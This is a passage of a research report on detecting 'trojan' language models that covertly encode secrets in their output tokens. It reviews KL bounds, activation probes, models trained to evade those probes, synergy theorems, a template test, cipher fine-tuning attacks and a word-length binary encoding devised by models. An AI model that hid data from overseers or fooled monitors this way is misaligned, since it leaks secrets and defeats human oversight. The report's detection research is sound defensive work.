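where $k$ is the number of tokens that come down to meet $t^\star$. Dividing everything by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The changes within the leveled group cancel out in the divergence, because $r$ is their geometric mean, and only the rescaling by $1/Z$ is left. The factor $(n-1)/n$ is there because the base model's top choice is already in the required bucket once in $n$ times, and then nothing has to change.

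Westphal and colleagues apply the bound to $n = 1{,}024$ buckets, or 10 bits per token. They suppose the base model's top two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and that $t^\star$ is always the second. Then $r = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.387$ and $Z \approx 0.975$. The minimum divergence is about 0.026 nats per token, or 0.037 bits (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). They conclude that this divergence is much smaller than the usual effect of fine-tuning.

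With 1,024 buckets, however, $t^\star$ can rarely be the second most likely token. The top two tokens are in at most two buckets, so the required bucket contains neither at least 99.8% of the time. The remaining probability is 0.2, so the best tokens in the other 1,022 buckets have an average probability of at most 0.0002.

A required token with a probability of 0.0001 is therefore a more realistic case. If all the remaining tokens are small as well, both of the top tokens have to come down to meet it:

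$$r = (0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.0001)^{1/3} \approx 0.025$$

$$Z \approx 3 \times 0.0247 + 0.2 \approx 0.274$$

| | Required token has probability 0.3 | Required token has probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum divergence per token | 0.026 nats | 1.3 nats |
| Minimum over 32 tokens | 0.8 nats | 41 nats |
| Required token's new probability | 40% | 9% |

The required departure from the base model is about 50 times what the published example suggests. This does not affect the theorem, but the example does not show that encoding 10 bits per token would pass for ordinary fine-tuning. The argument is much stronger for one bit per token. With two buckets, the base model's top choice is in the correct bucket about half the time, and when it is not, the correct bucket often contains a likely alternative.

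The perplexity bound has a similar weakness. It states that

$$\text{PPL}(Q) \ge 2^{(n-1)/n}$$

When the base model's top choice is in the required bucket, the trojan model can give that choice a probability of 1. Otherwise, it must give $t^\star$ at least as much probability as the top choice, which therefore gets at most one half. Averaging the two cases gives a minimum perplexity of 1.41 for one bit per token, and the minimum never exceeds 2 however many bits each token carries.

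This perplexity measures how well the trojan model predicts the base model's top choices. A defender would normally score the trojan model's text with the base model instead, as Westphal and colleagues did in their experiments. The ceiling of 2 does not apply to that measurement. The text's perplexity would be 3.3 if every required token had a probability of 0.3 under the base model, and 10,000 if every one had a probability of 0.0001. At 10,000, the text would be clearly abnormal.

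### What the bounds leave out

Both bounds apply to the model's probabilities before a token is picked, and a small change in those probabilities can change the text substantially. In the published example, the trojan model's top choice would differ from the base model's at 1,023 of every 1,024 positions. With one bit per token, it would differ at about half. A defender with the base model could run it over the suspect text and count these disagreements. Harmless fine-tuning also causes some disagreements, so the defender would need to compare the count with those from harmless fine-tunes of the same base model.

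The small costs also depend on software always taking the top choice. If it samples at random instead, the required token in the second example appears only 9% of the time, and the receiver could not read the payload. Reliable encoding under random sampling is much more expensive. Let $Q_s$ be the distribution of outputs for a secret $s$ and $\bar{Q}$ the average over all secrets. If the base model ignores the secret, then

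$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D(Q_s\,\|\,P)\bigr] = I(S;O) + D(\bar{Q}\,\|\,P)$$

$I(S;O)$ is the mutual information between the secret and the output, so each bit of information the output contains about the secret requires at least one bit of divergence. Hiding 10 bits per token would require a divergence of at least 10 bits per token, nearly 300 times the figure in the published example.

The two terms on the right also show how much a defender gains by knowing the secrets. In the toy model, a defender who sees only the text can use only the second term, an average divergence of 0.21 bits per token. A defender who also knows the secret behind each text can use both terms, which total 1.21 bits. An encoding with perfectly balanced buckets would reduce the second term to zero, so no test of the text alone could detect it, but the first term would still be one bit.

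Fine-tuning drift adds only to the second term, unless the training also made the model's replies depend on the secret. A defender can therefore keep the prompt and the text so far the same, change only the secret, and measure how much the suspect model's next-token probabilities shift. This test needs no base model. But a harmless model's probabilities will also shift a little when the prompt changes, and they will shift a lot if the model has a legitimate reason to use the secret.

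Westphal and colleagues also look for a test that doesn't require comparing normal text with payload-carrying text, but they search the model's activations for the secret.

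## Probing a model's activations for the secret

To hide a secret in its text, a trojan model has to determine which bucket each new token should come from. It does this in its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. The secret should therefore be easier to read from a trojan model's activations than from those of its base model, which doesn't encode it. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal and colleagues test this by training the same probes on both models and comparing the scores. The comparison doesn't rely on drift in the text, and their bounds on KL divergence and perplexity suggest that such drift is a poor sign of a secret.

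### The two probes

Westphal and colleagues drew 1,000 different four-letter secrets and put each one in a prompt with one of five general instructions, such as to write a short story. These instructions were not in the trojan models' training data, but the secret appeared in the format used in training, for example after the word "Key". Each model generated 32 tokens per prompt, with the most likely token chosen at each step. The researchers saved the activations at all 32 positions in four evenly spaced layers. In Llama 8B, each of these layers has 4,096 activations per position. They trained the probes on 800 outputs and tested them on the other 200.

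*Bit probes* suit a defender who knows the encoding. Each one is a logistic regression, which predicts a single payload bit $b_i$ from the activations $h_i$ at the matching position:

$$\Pr(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_i \cdot h_i + c_i)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c_i$. There are 32 probes per layer, so 128 for each model. Westphal and colleagues describe the defender as someone who knows the buckets, but training the probes seems to require less knowledge. The labels are payload bits, which anyone who knows the secrets and the letter code can compute. A defender who knew the secrets and guessed that the code was ASCII could train these probes without knowing any token's bucket.

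The *embedding probe* suits a defender who suspects a hidden message but knows nothing about the encoding. It tries to predict the secret itself, in the form of the embeddings of its four letters. Westphal and colleagues join the four embeddings into one list and reduce it to 128 numbers. This should lose nothing, because four letters with 26 options each can vary in at most 100 directions. They also join the activations from all 32 positions, which makes 131,072 numbers for Llama 8B, and reduce them to 256. Ridge regression then finds the matrix $W$ that minimizes

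$$\sum \lVert \phi(S) - W r \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Here $r$ is the reduced activations, $\phi(S)$ is the reduced embedding of the secret, and the sum runs over the training outputs. The second term, with $\alpha = 1$, penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. The score is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

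### The scores on trojan models

In the early and middle layers, bit probes did about as well on trojan models as on base models. In the final layer, they reached 95% to 100% on most trojan models but only about 60% on base models. The main exception was the encoding that took both its letter code and its buckets from embeddings. Bit probes also separated the fully fine-tuned Ministral from its base model less clearly than they separated the other trojan models from theirs.

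Westphal and colleagues average over all 32 bits. For ASCII, always predicting the most common value at each position would get about 71% of the bits right, so the 60% score is lower than it should be, and the reason is unclear. For the letter code from embeddings, where the baseline is 50%, a score of 60% would mean that the base models' activations revealed only a little about the secret.

The embedding probe also scored higher on trojan models, mostly in the final layer, but the gap was smaller. Westphal and colleagues report that the probe succeeded in every case, though they describe the separation as less clear for the fully fine-tuned Ministral.

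The first models were trained only on text that carried a payload, which could have made them unusually easy to detect. Westphal and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 16 models trained on a mix that was one quarter ordinary instruction data. Final-layer bit accuracy was at least 96% in 15 of them, and the embedding probe scored higher on all 16 than on the base model. In one Llama model, the similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.51. The abstract's claim of "up to 33% higher accuracy" seems to refer to this rise of 0.33, which is a difference in similarity, not accuracy.

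Cosine similarity is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many letters the probe got right. It can be roughly converted to accuracy if the letters' embeddings are evenly spaced and the probe's errors point in random directions. The letter nearest to each prediction would then be correct about 80% of the time at a similarity of 0.51, and a little under 20% at 0.18. A tester could easily measure this accuracy directly and compare it with the 3.8% expected from guessing.

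Westphal and colleagues tested five more trojan models in *Now You (Still) See Me*, with secrets drawn from all 95 printable characters. They added a small neural network as a second embedding probe. Ridge regression missed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the neural network missed Llama 8B, but each model was detected by at least one of the two probes.

### The masking control

This method might detect a trojan model only when the model's encoding is easy to read. To test this, Westphal and colleagues used the control described earlier, in which a mask computed from the secret flips some of the payload bits. The table gives final-layer bit accuracy for the masked models. LoRA is a lighter form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

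| Letter code before masking | Model | Base | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Llama 8B | 67% | 99% | 97% |
| ASCII | Ministral 8B | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| From embeddings | Llama 8B | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| From embeddings | Ministral 8B | 60% | 66% | 59% |

Westphal and colleagues count a model as detected if its 95% interval lies wholly above the base model's. By this rule, bit probes detected three of the eight masked models, while the embedding probe detected all except the fully fine-tuned Ministrals. With the embedding-based letter code, for example, similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.51 for Ministral with LoRA but fell to 0.22 with full fine-tuning.

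A bit probe can fail because the model never learned the masked code, so its tokens don't carry the bits in the labels. The exact-match rate of each masked model would show whether this had happened.

The control separates detection from recoverability. Classifiers given only the tokens did badly on masked payloads, but a probe still showed that the secret affected the model more than it affected the base model. Making the text harder to read may therefore not protect an attacker from a defender who can inspect the model's activations. However, a high probe score shows only that the secret is easy to find inside the model, so a defender must still find it in the text to prove that it leaves the model.

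### Base models hold the secret too

Every model processes the secret as part of its prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different activations, so in principle the activations determine the whole prompt, including the secret. If so, mutual information can't distinguish a trojan model from its base model, because the activations of both contain all 18.8 bits of a random four-letter secret. The models differ in how much of the secret a simple linear method can extract, which is a case of the V-information that Xu and colleagues defined.

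Base models can score well even by this measure. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the secret, and the base models' activations revealed a lot about it. This makes sense, since nothing else in the prompt was making the activations vary. The earlier experiment was similar, with five instructions for 1,000 secrets.

The base model's score also depends on the test. For base Llama, the embedding probe's similarity was 0.18 in the comparison with the mixed-data model and 0.34 in the masking experiment. The most likely cause is a different prompt format. The encoding cannot be the cause, because a base model has no encoding and the probe's target is always the secret's embedding. This gap of 0.16 is about as large as the gain from full fine-tuning on the masked Llama, which went from 0.34 to 0.49. No fixed score can therefore identify a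 trojan model, so a defender has to run the suspect model and its base model on the same prompts.

### Is the probe reading the output?

The final layer's activations exist to predict the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, the model computes each token's score $l_t$ by multiplying the activations $h$ by a list of numbers $u_t$ that belongs to that token:

$$l_t = u_t \cdot h$$

When software always picks the top-scoring token, $h$ determines the next token and therefore its bucket. A bit probe on the final layer may just be detecting the token that the model is about to write. Its accuracy would then be close to the share of bits that the model encodes correctly.

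The published numbers fit this explanation well. Of the 16 models trained on mixed data, 15 encoded between 94.8% and 98.9% of their bits correctly, and the bit probes reached 96% on 15 of the 16. The exception in encoding accuracy is the fully fine-tuned Ministral, whose listed bit accuracy of 53.1% is impossibly low for its exact-match rate. The probe may well have failed on the same model. If the labels came from a different version of the letter code than the one the model had learned, that would explain both low figures. The same mistake might explain why bit probes had trouble with this encoding in the first experiment.

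A defender who knows the entire encoding would gain little from a probe that reads the output, because they can read the bits directly from the text. The probe is more useful to someone who has guessed the letter code but not the buckets.

The model's encoding mistakes make it easy to check what information the probe uses. With 200 test outputs and 3% of bits wrong, the model would have chosen the wrong bucket at about 190 positions. If the probe predicts the bucket the model used at those positions, it is reading the output, but if it predicts the bit the model should have encoded, it is decoding the secret from elsewhere in the activations.

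The embedding probe could also be recovering the secret from the output text, since it uses the final layer at all 32 positions. A tester could train the same ridge regression on the embeddings of the output tokens and check whether the activations provide any additional information. The masking control doesn't rule out that the probe relies on the output, because the masked text still contains enough information to identify the secret.

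Another useful test would give both models the same ordinary continuation after each prompt, instead of letting each write its own. The continuation would carry no payload, and the models would differ only in how they process the secret. A trojan model would presumably still raise the scores of tokens from the payload's buckets, so a probe could detect that it was encoding the secret.

### No harmless fine-tune for comparison

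Suspect models are nearly always fine-tuned, and most fine-tuned models are harmless, so a defender needs to know what share of harmless fine-tuned models the probes would flag. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* compares trojan models only with their base models and describes no harmlessly fine-tuned control. The mixed-data experiment shows that ordinary instruction data does not remove the signal, but it doesn't test whether training on such data alone could produce one.

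*Now You (Still) See Me* sets its threshold at a false-positive rate of 5%, but Westphal and colleagues obtain this figure by refitting the probe to the unmodified base model, so it describes how much one clean model's score varies between runs. Citing the consequences of wrongly flagging benign fine-tunes, they flag a model only if its score exceeds the threshold in every layer they track. This rule probably lowers the false-positive rate, but the experiment includes no benign fine-tunes, so the rate for them is unknown.

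Harmless training might raise the score. For example, a company could fine-tune a model to copy order numbers from emails into a form, or to find passwords in documents and black them out. Either task could train the model to represent short strings in its prompt more clearly than before, so the probe might flag the model even though it leaks nothing.

Other kinds of drift should matter less. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects with their original versions. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens revealed the subject, even on unrelated web text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". But this shift is the same whatever the input says, so it can't help a probe tell one secret from another.

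Still, in the study, mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed the traces, so a laboratory trojan trained for one narrow purpose may be much easier to detect than a careful attacker's model. The results on mixed data partly reduce this concern for probes that look for the secret, although three quarters of that data still carried payloads.

The obvious remedy is to run the probes on a range of harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, including some that handle codes or names. Even if twenty such models produced no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for a related problem, finding the secret phrase that makes a tampered model misbehave. Its method scores every token in the vocabulary by how the suspect model's weights differ from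 a trusted model's, then standardizes each score against a population of clean fine-tunes. In many cases, the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of 49,152 or more was part of the phrase.

A defender without a collection of clean fine-tunes might be able to make a closer reference model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) starts from a public model that it assumes to be clean and uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. A defender who suspects a trojan could similarly train the clean model to match the suspect model's activations on prompts without secrets. The copy should pick up the suspect model's harmless changes but not its encoding, and it could replace the base model in the comparison.

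A check based on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks needs no other model. A defender who suspects ASCII could shuffle the 26 letter codes among the letters, compute new labels from this invented code, and train a second set of bit probes on the same activations. If a harmless model represents the prompt's letters clearly, its probes should score about the same with both codes. Probes on a trojan model should score much higher with the real code, because the model prepares those specific bits at those positions. A large gap would be hard to explain by innocent fine-tuning, but the check fails if the defender has guessed the wrong letter code.

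### A probe that was tested on harmless models

The idea for the secret probes came partly from work on a different attack. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, which a customer can use to teach the model a cipher. The model then answers harmful questions in cipher that it would refuse in plain English. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect such questions in versions of Llama 70B. The probe predicts whether an input is harmful from the layer 32 activations at its last token.

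This single probe was trained on activations from many fine-tuned models, half harmless and half trained on ciphers, then tested on models outside the training set. Its accuracy was at least 99.6% on three new kinds of harmless fine-tune, and 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% on three new ciphers. The abstract's "over 99%" therefore omits the 96.8% result. The most elaborate of these ciphers hides each word of a question at the end of a line of poetry. A fine-tuned model asked to judge its own inputs caught only 88.5% of those questions, and a standard moderation filter caught almost none.

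Unlike the secret probes, this design includes harmless fine-tunes in both training and testing, and the defender can use the finished probe on a new model without its base model or new labels. But the defender needs examples of the attack beforehand. A probe trained only on plain English did poorly on ciphers, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it greatly.

However, the harmless and malicious examples were not well matched. Youstra and colleagues used the cipher-trained models only with harmful questions in cipher. The probe could therefore have learned to recognize encoded input, or models that understand ciphers, instead of harm. A steganalysis classifier can fail in the same way if it learns to recognize machine writing rather than hidden messages. Testing the probe on harmless questions in cipher would show how often it mistakes them for harmful ones.

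The two kinds of probe also work best in different layers. The cipher probe worked in most of the middle layers and got worse near the start and end of the network, while the secret probes worked best in the final layer. A model may well represent whether a question is harmful early, because that affects the whole reply, whereas the bucket of the next token matters only when the model is about to choose that token. This difference is another reason to suspect that the secret probes partly read the output.

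High accuracy on ciphers is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect hidden payloads. Youstra and colleagues mention a channel much closer to the ones in this report, in which the wording of a harmless refusal reveals the answer to a multiple-choice question. They did not train their probe on it and left the test for later work.

### What the defender needs

Probing for the secret requires the model's weights, or at least software that records activations as the model runs. Westphal and colleagues describe detection from outputs alone as an open problem. Probing takes little compute, since hardware that can already run the model can process 1,000 outputs of 32 tokens each quickly.

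The comparison also requires the right base model. If an attacker describes a trojan as an original model, or names the wrong base model, the defender has no proper baseline.

Finally, the defender has to guess what kind of secret the model leaks and what kind of prompt makes the model leak it. The embedding probe doesn't require knowing the encoding, but it needs examples of the secret, divided into parts such as letters or digits. A model that leaks only account numbers might appear not to leak anything in a test with four-letter passwords.

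The style of the prompt can matter just as much. Trojan models trained on TrojanStego-style instructions hid between 11% and 61% of secrets without error when given other general instructions, but only 0% to 5% when asked to summarize Wikipedia passages. A defender who tested such a model only on summaries might find nothing, because the model would barely be encoding. The tests by Westphal and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the secret as it had appeared in training, which a real defender could not count on doing. Testing several formats and types of task would be safer, as would reporting the scores for each separately, since an average could hide the single format that triggers the encoding.

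## Checking whether a probe still works on a model trained against it

An attacker who expects a defender to inspect a model's activations may adapt the model in advance. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal and colleagues tested five trojan models before and after such an adaptation. Their probes stopped flagging the adapted models, but worked again with a narrower set of test prompts.

### The rule for flagging a model

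The test uses the embedding probe that Westphal and colleagues introduced in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, which predicts the secret's embedding without knowing the encoding. One version of the probe is a ridge regression and the other a small neural network. Each layer gets a score, the mean absolute cosine similarity between the prediction and the truth:

$$q_\ell = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\cos(f_\ell(R_\ell),\ \phi(S))|\,\bigr]$$

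$R_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ while the model writes 32 tokens, $f_\ell$ is the probe for that layer, and $\phi(S)$ is the embedding of the secret. Because of the absolute value, a useless probe scores slightly above zero. If the embedding has 128 dimensions, two unrelated directions score about 0.07 on average.

The threshold for each layer, $q^\star_\ell$, comes from the base model. Westphal and colleagues measure the base model's score repeatedly and take the 95th percentile. They do this at four layers, located a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network and at its end. They flag a model only if

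$$q_\ell > q^\star_\ell \quad \text{for every tracked layer } \ell$$

Before the models were trained against the probe, each of its two versions flagged four of the five models, and together they flagged all five. After that training, neither version flagged any of the models, whose exact-match rates were between 58% and 79%.

| Model | Exact match before adaptation | Exact match after adaptation |
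|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 8B | 52.5% | 72.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.5% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5% | 58.2% |

Westphal and colleagues deliberately stopped training the original trojans early, so those models could probably have done better. The adapted models' higher rates therefore don't mean that hiding from a probe improves the encoding. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the adapted models either. On six of them, the adapted models scored an average of 3.9 percentage points below the base models, compared with 2.7 before adaptation.

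The neural network was a held-out check, so its failure suggests that a defender can't rely on keeping the exact probe secret. But the two probes are less independent than they seem, because both use the same 256 numbers, which principal component analysis extracts from the activations. If the secret is missing from those numbers, no classifier that uses them can find it. Widening the neural network changed the result only for Phi-4, which a very wide network flagged. A defender who wants a more independent check should change the features as well as the classifier.

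### One normal layer is enough

These verdicts depend heavily on the all-layer rule. A model passes if at least one of its four scores is inside the base model's normal range, even if the others are far above it. A model that "evaded the probe" may therefore have normal scores in anywhere from one to all four layers.

The obvious alternative is to flag a model if any layer exceeds its threshold. This would catch more trojans but also cause more false alarms. How many depends on whether a clean model's scores at different layers rise and fall together:

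| Rule | False-positive rate if layers are independent | False-positive rate if layers move together |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer above its 95th percentile | 0.0006% | 5% |
| Any layer above its 95th percentile | 18.5% | 5% |
| Any layer above its 98.7th percentile | 5% | 1.3% |

So the all-layer rule may be far stricter than its 5% threshold suggests. With the higher threshold in the last row, a defender could look for a single suspicious layer and still keep the false-positive rate at or below about 5%. These rates apply only to an unmodified base model, not to harmless fine-tunes.

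An any-layer rule might have flagged some of the adapted models, perhaps all five, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to be sure. With ridge regression, the adapted models' scores fell to about the threshold, so a few layers may have been just above it. With the neural network, Westphal and colleagues attribute the missed detections to scores that reached the base model's range in at least one tracked layer. The other three layers could still have scored well above that range.

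One or two flags among the five models would be weak evidence. If layers are independent, a rule that flags a model when any layer exceeds the 95th percentile would flag about one in five clean base models. At that rate, it would flag three or more of five clean models only about 5% of the time.

### What the adapted models still reveal

Both probes try to predict the secret's embedding, so their failure doesn't mean every other test would fail. The adapted models still encode their secrets in ASCII, use fixed buckets, and get about 98% to 99% of bits right. A defender can therefore learn the buckets from labeled outputs without looking at the activations.

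It should also be hard to train a model to evade a bit probe on its final layer, because that layer determines the next token's bucket. A defender would need to test this, since reducing the activations to 256 numbers could remove the signal here too. If a model passes an embedding probe, a defender should still run at least a bit probe and a recoverability test before concluding that the model does not hide messages.

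### How two uninformative clues can reveal a secret together

Westphal and colleagues attribute their probes' failure to *synergy*, the information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) illustrates synergy with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

Suppose half of all prompts begin with "Please" and half with "Could you", and let $N$ be 0 for "Please" and 1 for "Could you". The secret is a random bit $S$. One of the model's activations, $A$, is the XOR of the two:

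| Secret $S$ | Phrasing $N$ | Activation $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ("Please") | 0 |
| 0 | 1 ("Could you") | 1 |
| 1 | 0 ("Please") | 1 |
| 1 | 1 ("Could you") | 0 |

Whatever the secret is, $A$ is 1 half the time, so it reveals nothing alone. The phrasing reveals nothing either. But anyone who knows both can work out the secret. In bits of mutual information, this gives

$$I(S;A,N) - I(S;A) - I(S;N) = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$$

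A probe given only $A$ would do no better than chance on a mixture of both phrasings. But if every prompt begins with "Please", $A$ equals the secret, and even the simplest probe can recover it.

The quantity on the left is the *interaction information*. Williams and Beer criticize it as a measure of synergy because it subtracts *redundancy*, the information that both sources provide separately. In one of their examples, two sources have a synergy of 0.33 bits and a redundancy of 0.58 bits, so the interaction information is −0.25 bits despite the synergy. If a trojan model's secret is random, the phrasing alone reveals nothing about it, so there is no redundancy to subtract.

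### What the two theorems prove

Westphal and colleagues simplify a trojan model's activations into two parts. One part, $N$, depends only on how the prompt is phrased. The rest is the content part, $A$, which contains the ordinary content of the reply, $C$. Together, $A$ and $N$ determine the output.

Two conditions define successful evasion. The output must still reveal the secret to the receiver, with at most $\delta$ bits of uncertainty left. And for any given secret and content, $A$ must have exactly the same distribution as in the base model, so that a detector looking at $A$ sees nothing unusual. Under these conditions, the first theorem states that

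$$I(S;A,N) - I(S;A) - I(S;N) \ge H(S \mid C) - \delta$$

If the secret is absent from the content part $A$, it can be read only from $A$ and the phrasing $N$ together. The output reveals all but $\delta$ bits of the secret, and $A$ and $N$ determine the output, so together they must reveal at least as much. Once the content is known, $A$ has the same distribution for every secret, so it reveals nothing more about the secret. $N$ alone reveals nothing because it is independent of the secret, so all the information must come from the combination.

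The size of the secret gives the bound a number. Four characters chosen at random from 95 have an entropy of

$$\log_2(95^4) \approx 26.3 \text{ bits}$$

If the content says nothing about the secret and the receiver makes no mistakes, all 26.3 bits must be synergistic.

The real receivers make mistakes. By Fano's inequality, Ministral's exact-match rate of 79.2% leaves at most 6.2 bits of uncertainty, and Phi-4's rate of 58.2% leaves at most 12.0 bits. The theorem therefore requires at least 20 bits of synergy for Ministral and 14 for Phi-4, if they meet its conditions.

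The second theorem concerns a defender who limits the variation in phrasing. If

$$H(N \mid A, C) < H(S \mid C) - \delta$$

then the content part can't match the base model's for every secret:

$$D\bigl(P_{A \mid S=s,\,C=c}\ \|\ P^{\text{base}}_{A \mid C=c}\bigr) > 0$$

for at least some secrets $s$ and contents $c$ that occur with positive probability. Phrasing can hide only as many bits of the secret as it has bits of variation, and any remaining information has to appear in the content part. To hide 20 bits, the phrasing would need as much variation as about a million equally likely ways to ask for the same thing. For 14 bits, it would need about 16,000.

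A list of 2,000 prompts contains at most $\log_2 2000 \approx 11$ bits of variation. The theorem's condition therefore holds for any such list, however diverse its phrasing, unless something other than the prompts adds variation. Yet the probes flagged none of the adapted models on 2,000 diverse prompts. The theorem guarantees that the secret affects the content part, but not that a small probe can learn to recover it from 1,600 training examples.

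### The template test

To reduce variation in phrasing, Westphal and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts from a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and varied only the words in brackets. Each prompt also contained a new random secret. They trained the probes on 80% of the prompts, tested them on the rest, and ran the base model on the same kind of prompts for comparison.

The prompt set initially contained 250 template prompts and 1,750 diverse ones. Template prompts then replaced diverse ones 250 at a time until all 2,000 came from the template. The probes' scores on the adapted models rose as the share of template prompts increased. When all the prompts came from the template, both ridge regression and the neural network separated all five adapted models from their base models.

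The models also had to keep encoding their secrets, since otherwise the probes might have been detecting something else. Exact-match rates changed little for four of the five models:

| Adapted model | Diverse prompts | Template prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 8B | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.3% | 66.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 58.2% | 52.3% |

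Phi-4 lost about six percentage points, but it still transmitted more than half of its secrets without error.

The comparison with the base model is necessary because even base models revealed a lot about the secret in the fixed-prompt control, where only the secret changed. Without that comparison, a defender who tested a suspect model on nearly identical prompts might mistake this normal effect for a hidden message.

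The template test leaves enough variety in the prompts for the trojan and base models to differ. But the researchers did not run it on harmless fine-tunes, so its false-positive rate on those models is unknown.

The descriptions of the test are also inconsistent about how many templates it used. The main text mentions 6,000 prompts in the single form above, enough for three runs, but an appendix describes three templates. Results from one template would be weaker evidence, because they might depend on its wording.

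### Is synergy the right explanation?

The template helped, as the theorems predicted. However, Westphal and colleagues did not measure how much variation in phrasing remained in the activations or how much of the secret was synergistic, and a simpler explanation of their result is possible.

Diverse prompts cause large differences in a model's activations. When principal component analysis reduces these activations to 256 numbers, it keeps the largest differences and may discard the smaller ones that the secret causes. With template prompts, the secret accounts for a larger share of the variation, so the reduction should preserve more of its effect. This could help a probe even if the model never combined the secret with the phrasing. The fixed-prompt control shows a similar effect in base models, which were not trained to hide anything.

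A defender could distinguish between the explanations by training a probe on one template and testing it on another. If the secret is combined with the phrasing, the probe should do much worse on the new template. In the XOR example, a probe trained on "Please" prompts would be wrong every time on "Could you" prompts. If the template only reduces noise, the probe should still work fairly well. Another useful check would be to train a probe on diverse prompts without reducing the activations to 256 numbers.

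The theorems' assumptions are also hard to apply to real models, because nobody has a procedure for dividing activations into a content part and a phrasing part. A defender who has the weights can see both parts, so a sufficiently powerful detector could recover the secret even from a model that satisfied the evasion conditions perfectly, as Westphal and colleagues acknowledge.

The requirement of a perfect match with the base model is especially unrealistic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts that produced the same activations. Fine-tuning shifts these activations slightly, so the exact values in a fine-tuned model will almost never occur in its base model. If the requirement is taken literally, the KL divergence between the two models' activation distributions would be infinite for nearly any fine-tuned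 model, harmless or not. The theorems make sense only if differences too small to detect don't count. Westphal and colleagues make this assumption for the small traces that the secret and the phrasing leave in a base model.

Random sampling also complicates the test, because each sampled token affects the model's later activations. This adds variation that doesn't come from the prompt's content or phrasing. A template doesn't remove this variation, but a defender can remove it by running the test at temperature 0.

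### An attacker who expects the template test

The adapted models had to evade probes on diverse prompts, but nobody has yet trained a trojan to also evade the template test. Dimgba and Williams argue that reports on text detectors should name the generators, channels and populations behind their results. Reports on the template test should be similarly specific, since it worked on five models, one kind of adaptation and four-character secrets.

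The second theorem shows that some information about the secret must remain in the content part, but it does not guarantee that the test would still work after a new adaptation. The remaining information might be readable only in combination with the topic of the prompt, so a simple probe could fail even if every prompt had the same phrasing. If the defender also fixed the topic, the test would again be the fixed-prompt test, in which the secret can also be recovered from base models.

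Defenders can make the test harder to anticipate by writing new templates for each suspect model and keeping them private. They can also test their detectors first by having a separate team adapt a trojan to the template test, then checking whether the probes still flag it.

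## Looking for encodings that a model chose itself

A defender who suspects a trojan can put known secrets into prompts and check whether they affect the model. Detection is harder when a model devises its own encoding, because the defender has no labeled payloads, the encoding may change from one text to the next, and the defender may have no clean version of the model for comparison. The defender can still search the text for patterns that models have used before, or check whether the text helps one reader more than another.

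### Messages in places nobody specified

Tailor and colleagues studied what models do when they are free to choose part of an encoding. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to answer ordinary requests while hiding a phrase of up to 20 characters. Each prompt gave one of six rules for turning the phrase into symbols:

- 8-bit binary;
- hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits from 0 to F;
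- Base64, which uses an alphabet of 64 characters;
- a fixed substitution of one letter for another;
- the first letters of successive sentences;
- the first letters of every other sentence.

Only the two sentence rules specified where the symbols should go in the text. The 7,200 texts include 400 from each model under each rule.

The program that searched these texts had an advantage over a real defender because it already had the phrase and only needed to check whether any method on its list would extract it. The original list covered obvious forms, such as a string of zeros and ones written out in the reply. Gemini could read the phrase in 331 of its own 400 texts under the binary rule, but the program found no binary strings in them.

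The bits were in the words. One text began "That old union was soon made the first", and its word lengths spell a letter:

| Word | That | old | union | was | soon | made | the | first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even lengths stand for 0 and odd lengths for 1, so the eight words give 01110011, the ASCII code for "s". Decoded the same way, these and the next 88 words spell "serene lakes", including the space. The encoding made the prose worse, and a later part of the passage reads "their huge gains via huge news deals made now".

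After studying the texts, Tailor and colleagues added six extraction methods to the program. These found messages in 706 more texts, in patterns that the prompts had not specified:

| Where the symbols were | Texts |
|---|---|
| Odd and even word lengths | 158 |
| Words beginning with A–M or N–Z | 163 |
| First letters, converted to hexadecimal digits by their place in the alphabet | 146 |
| Word lengths, read as hexadecimal digits | 38 |
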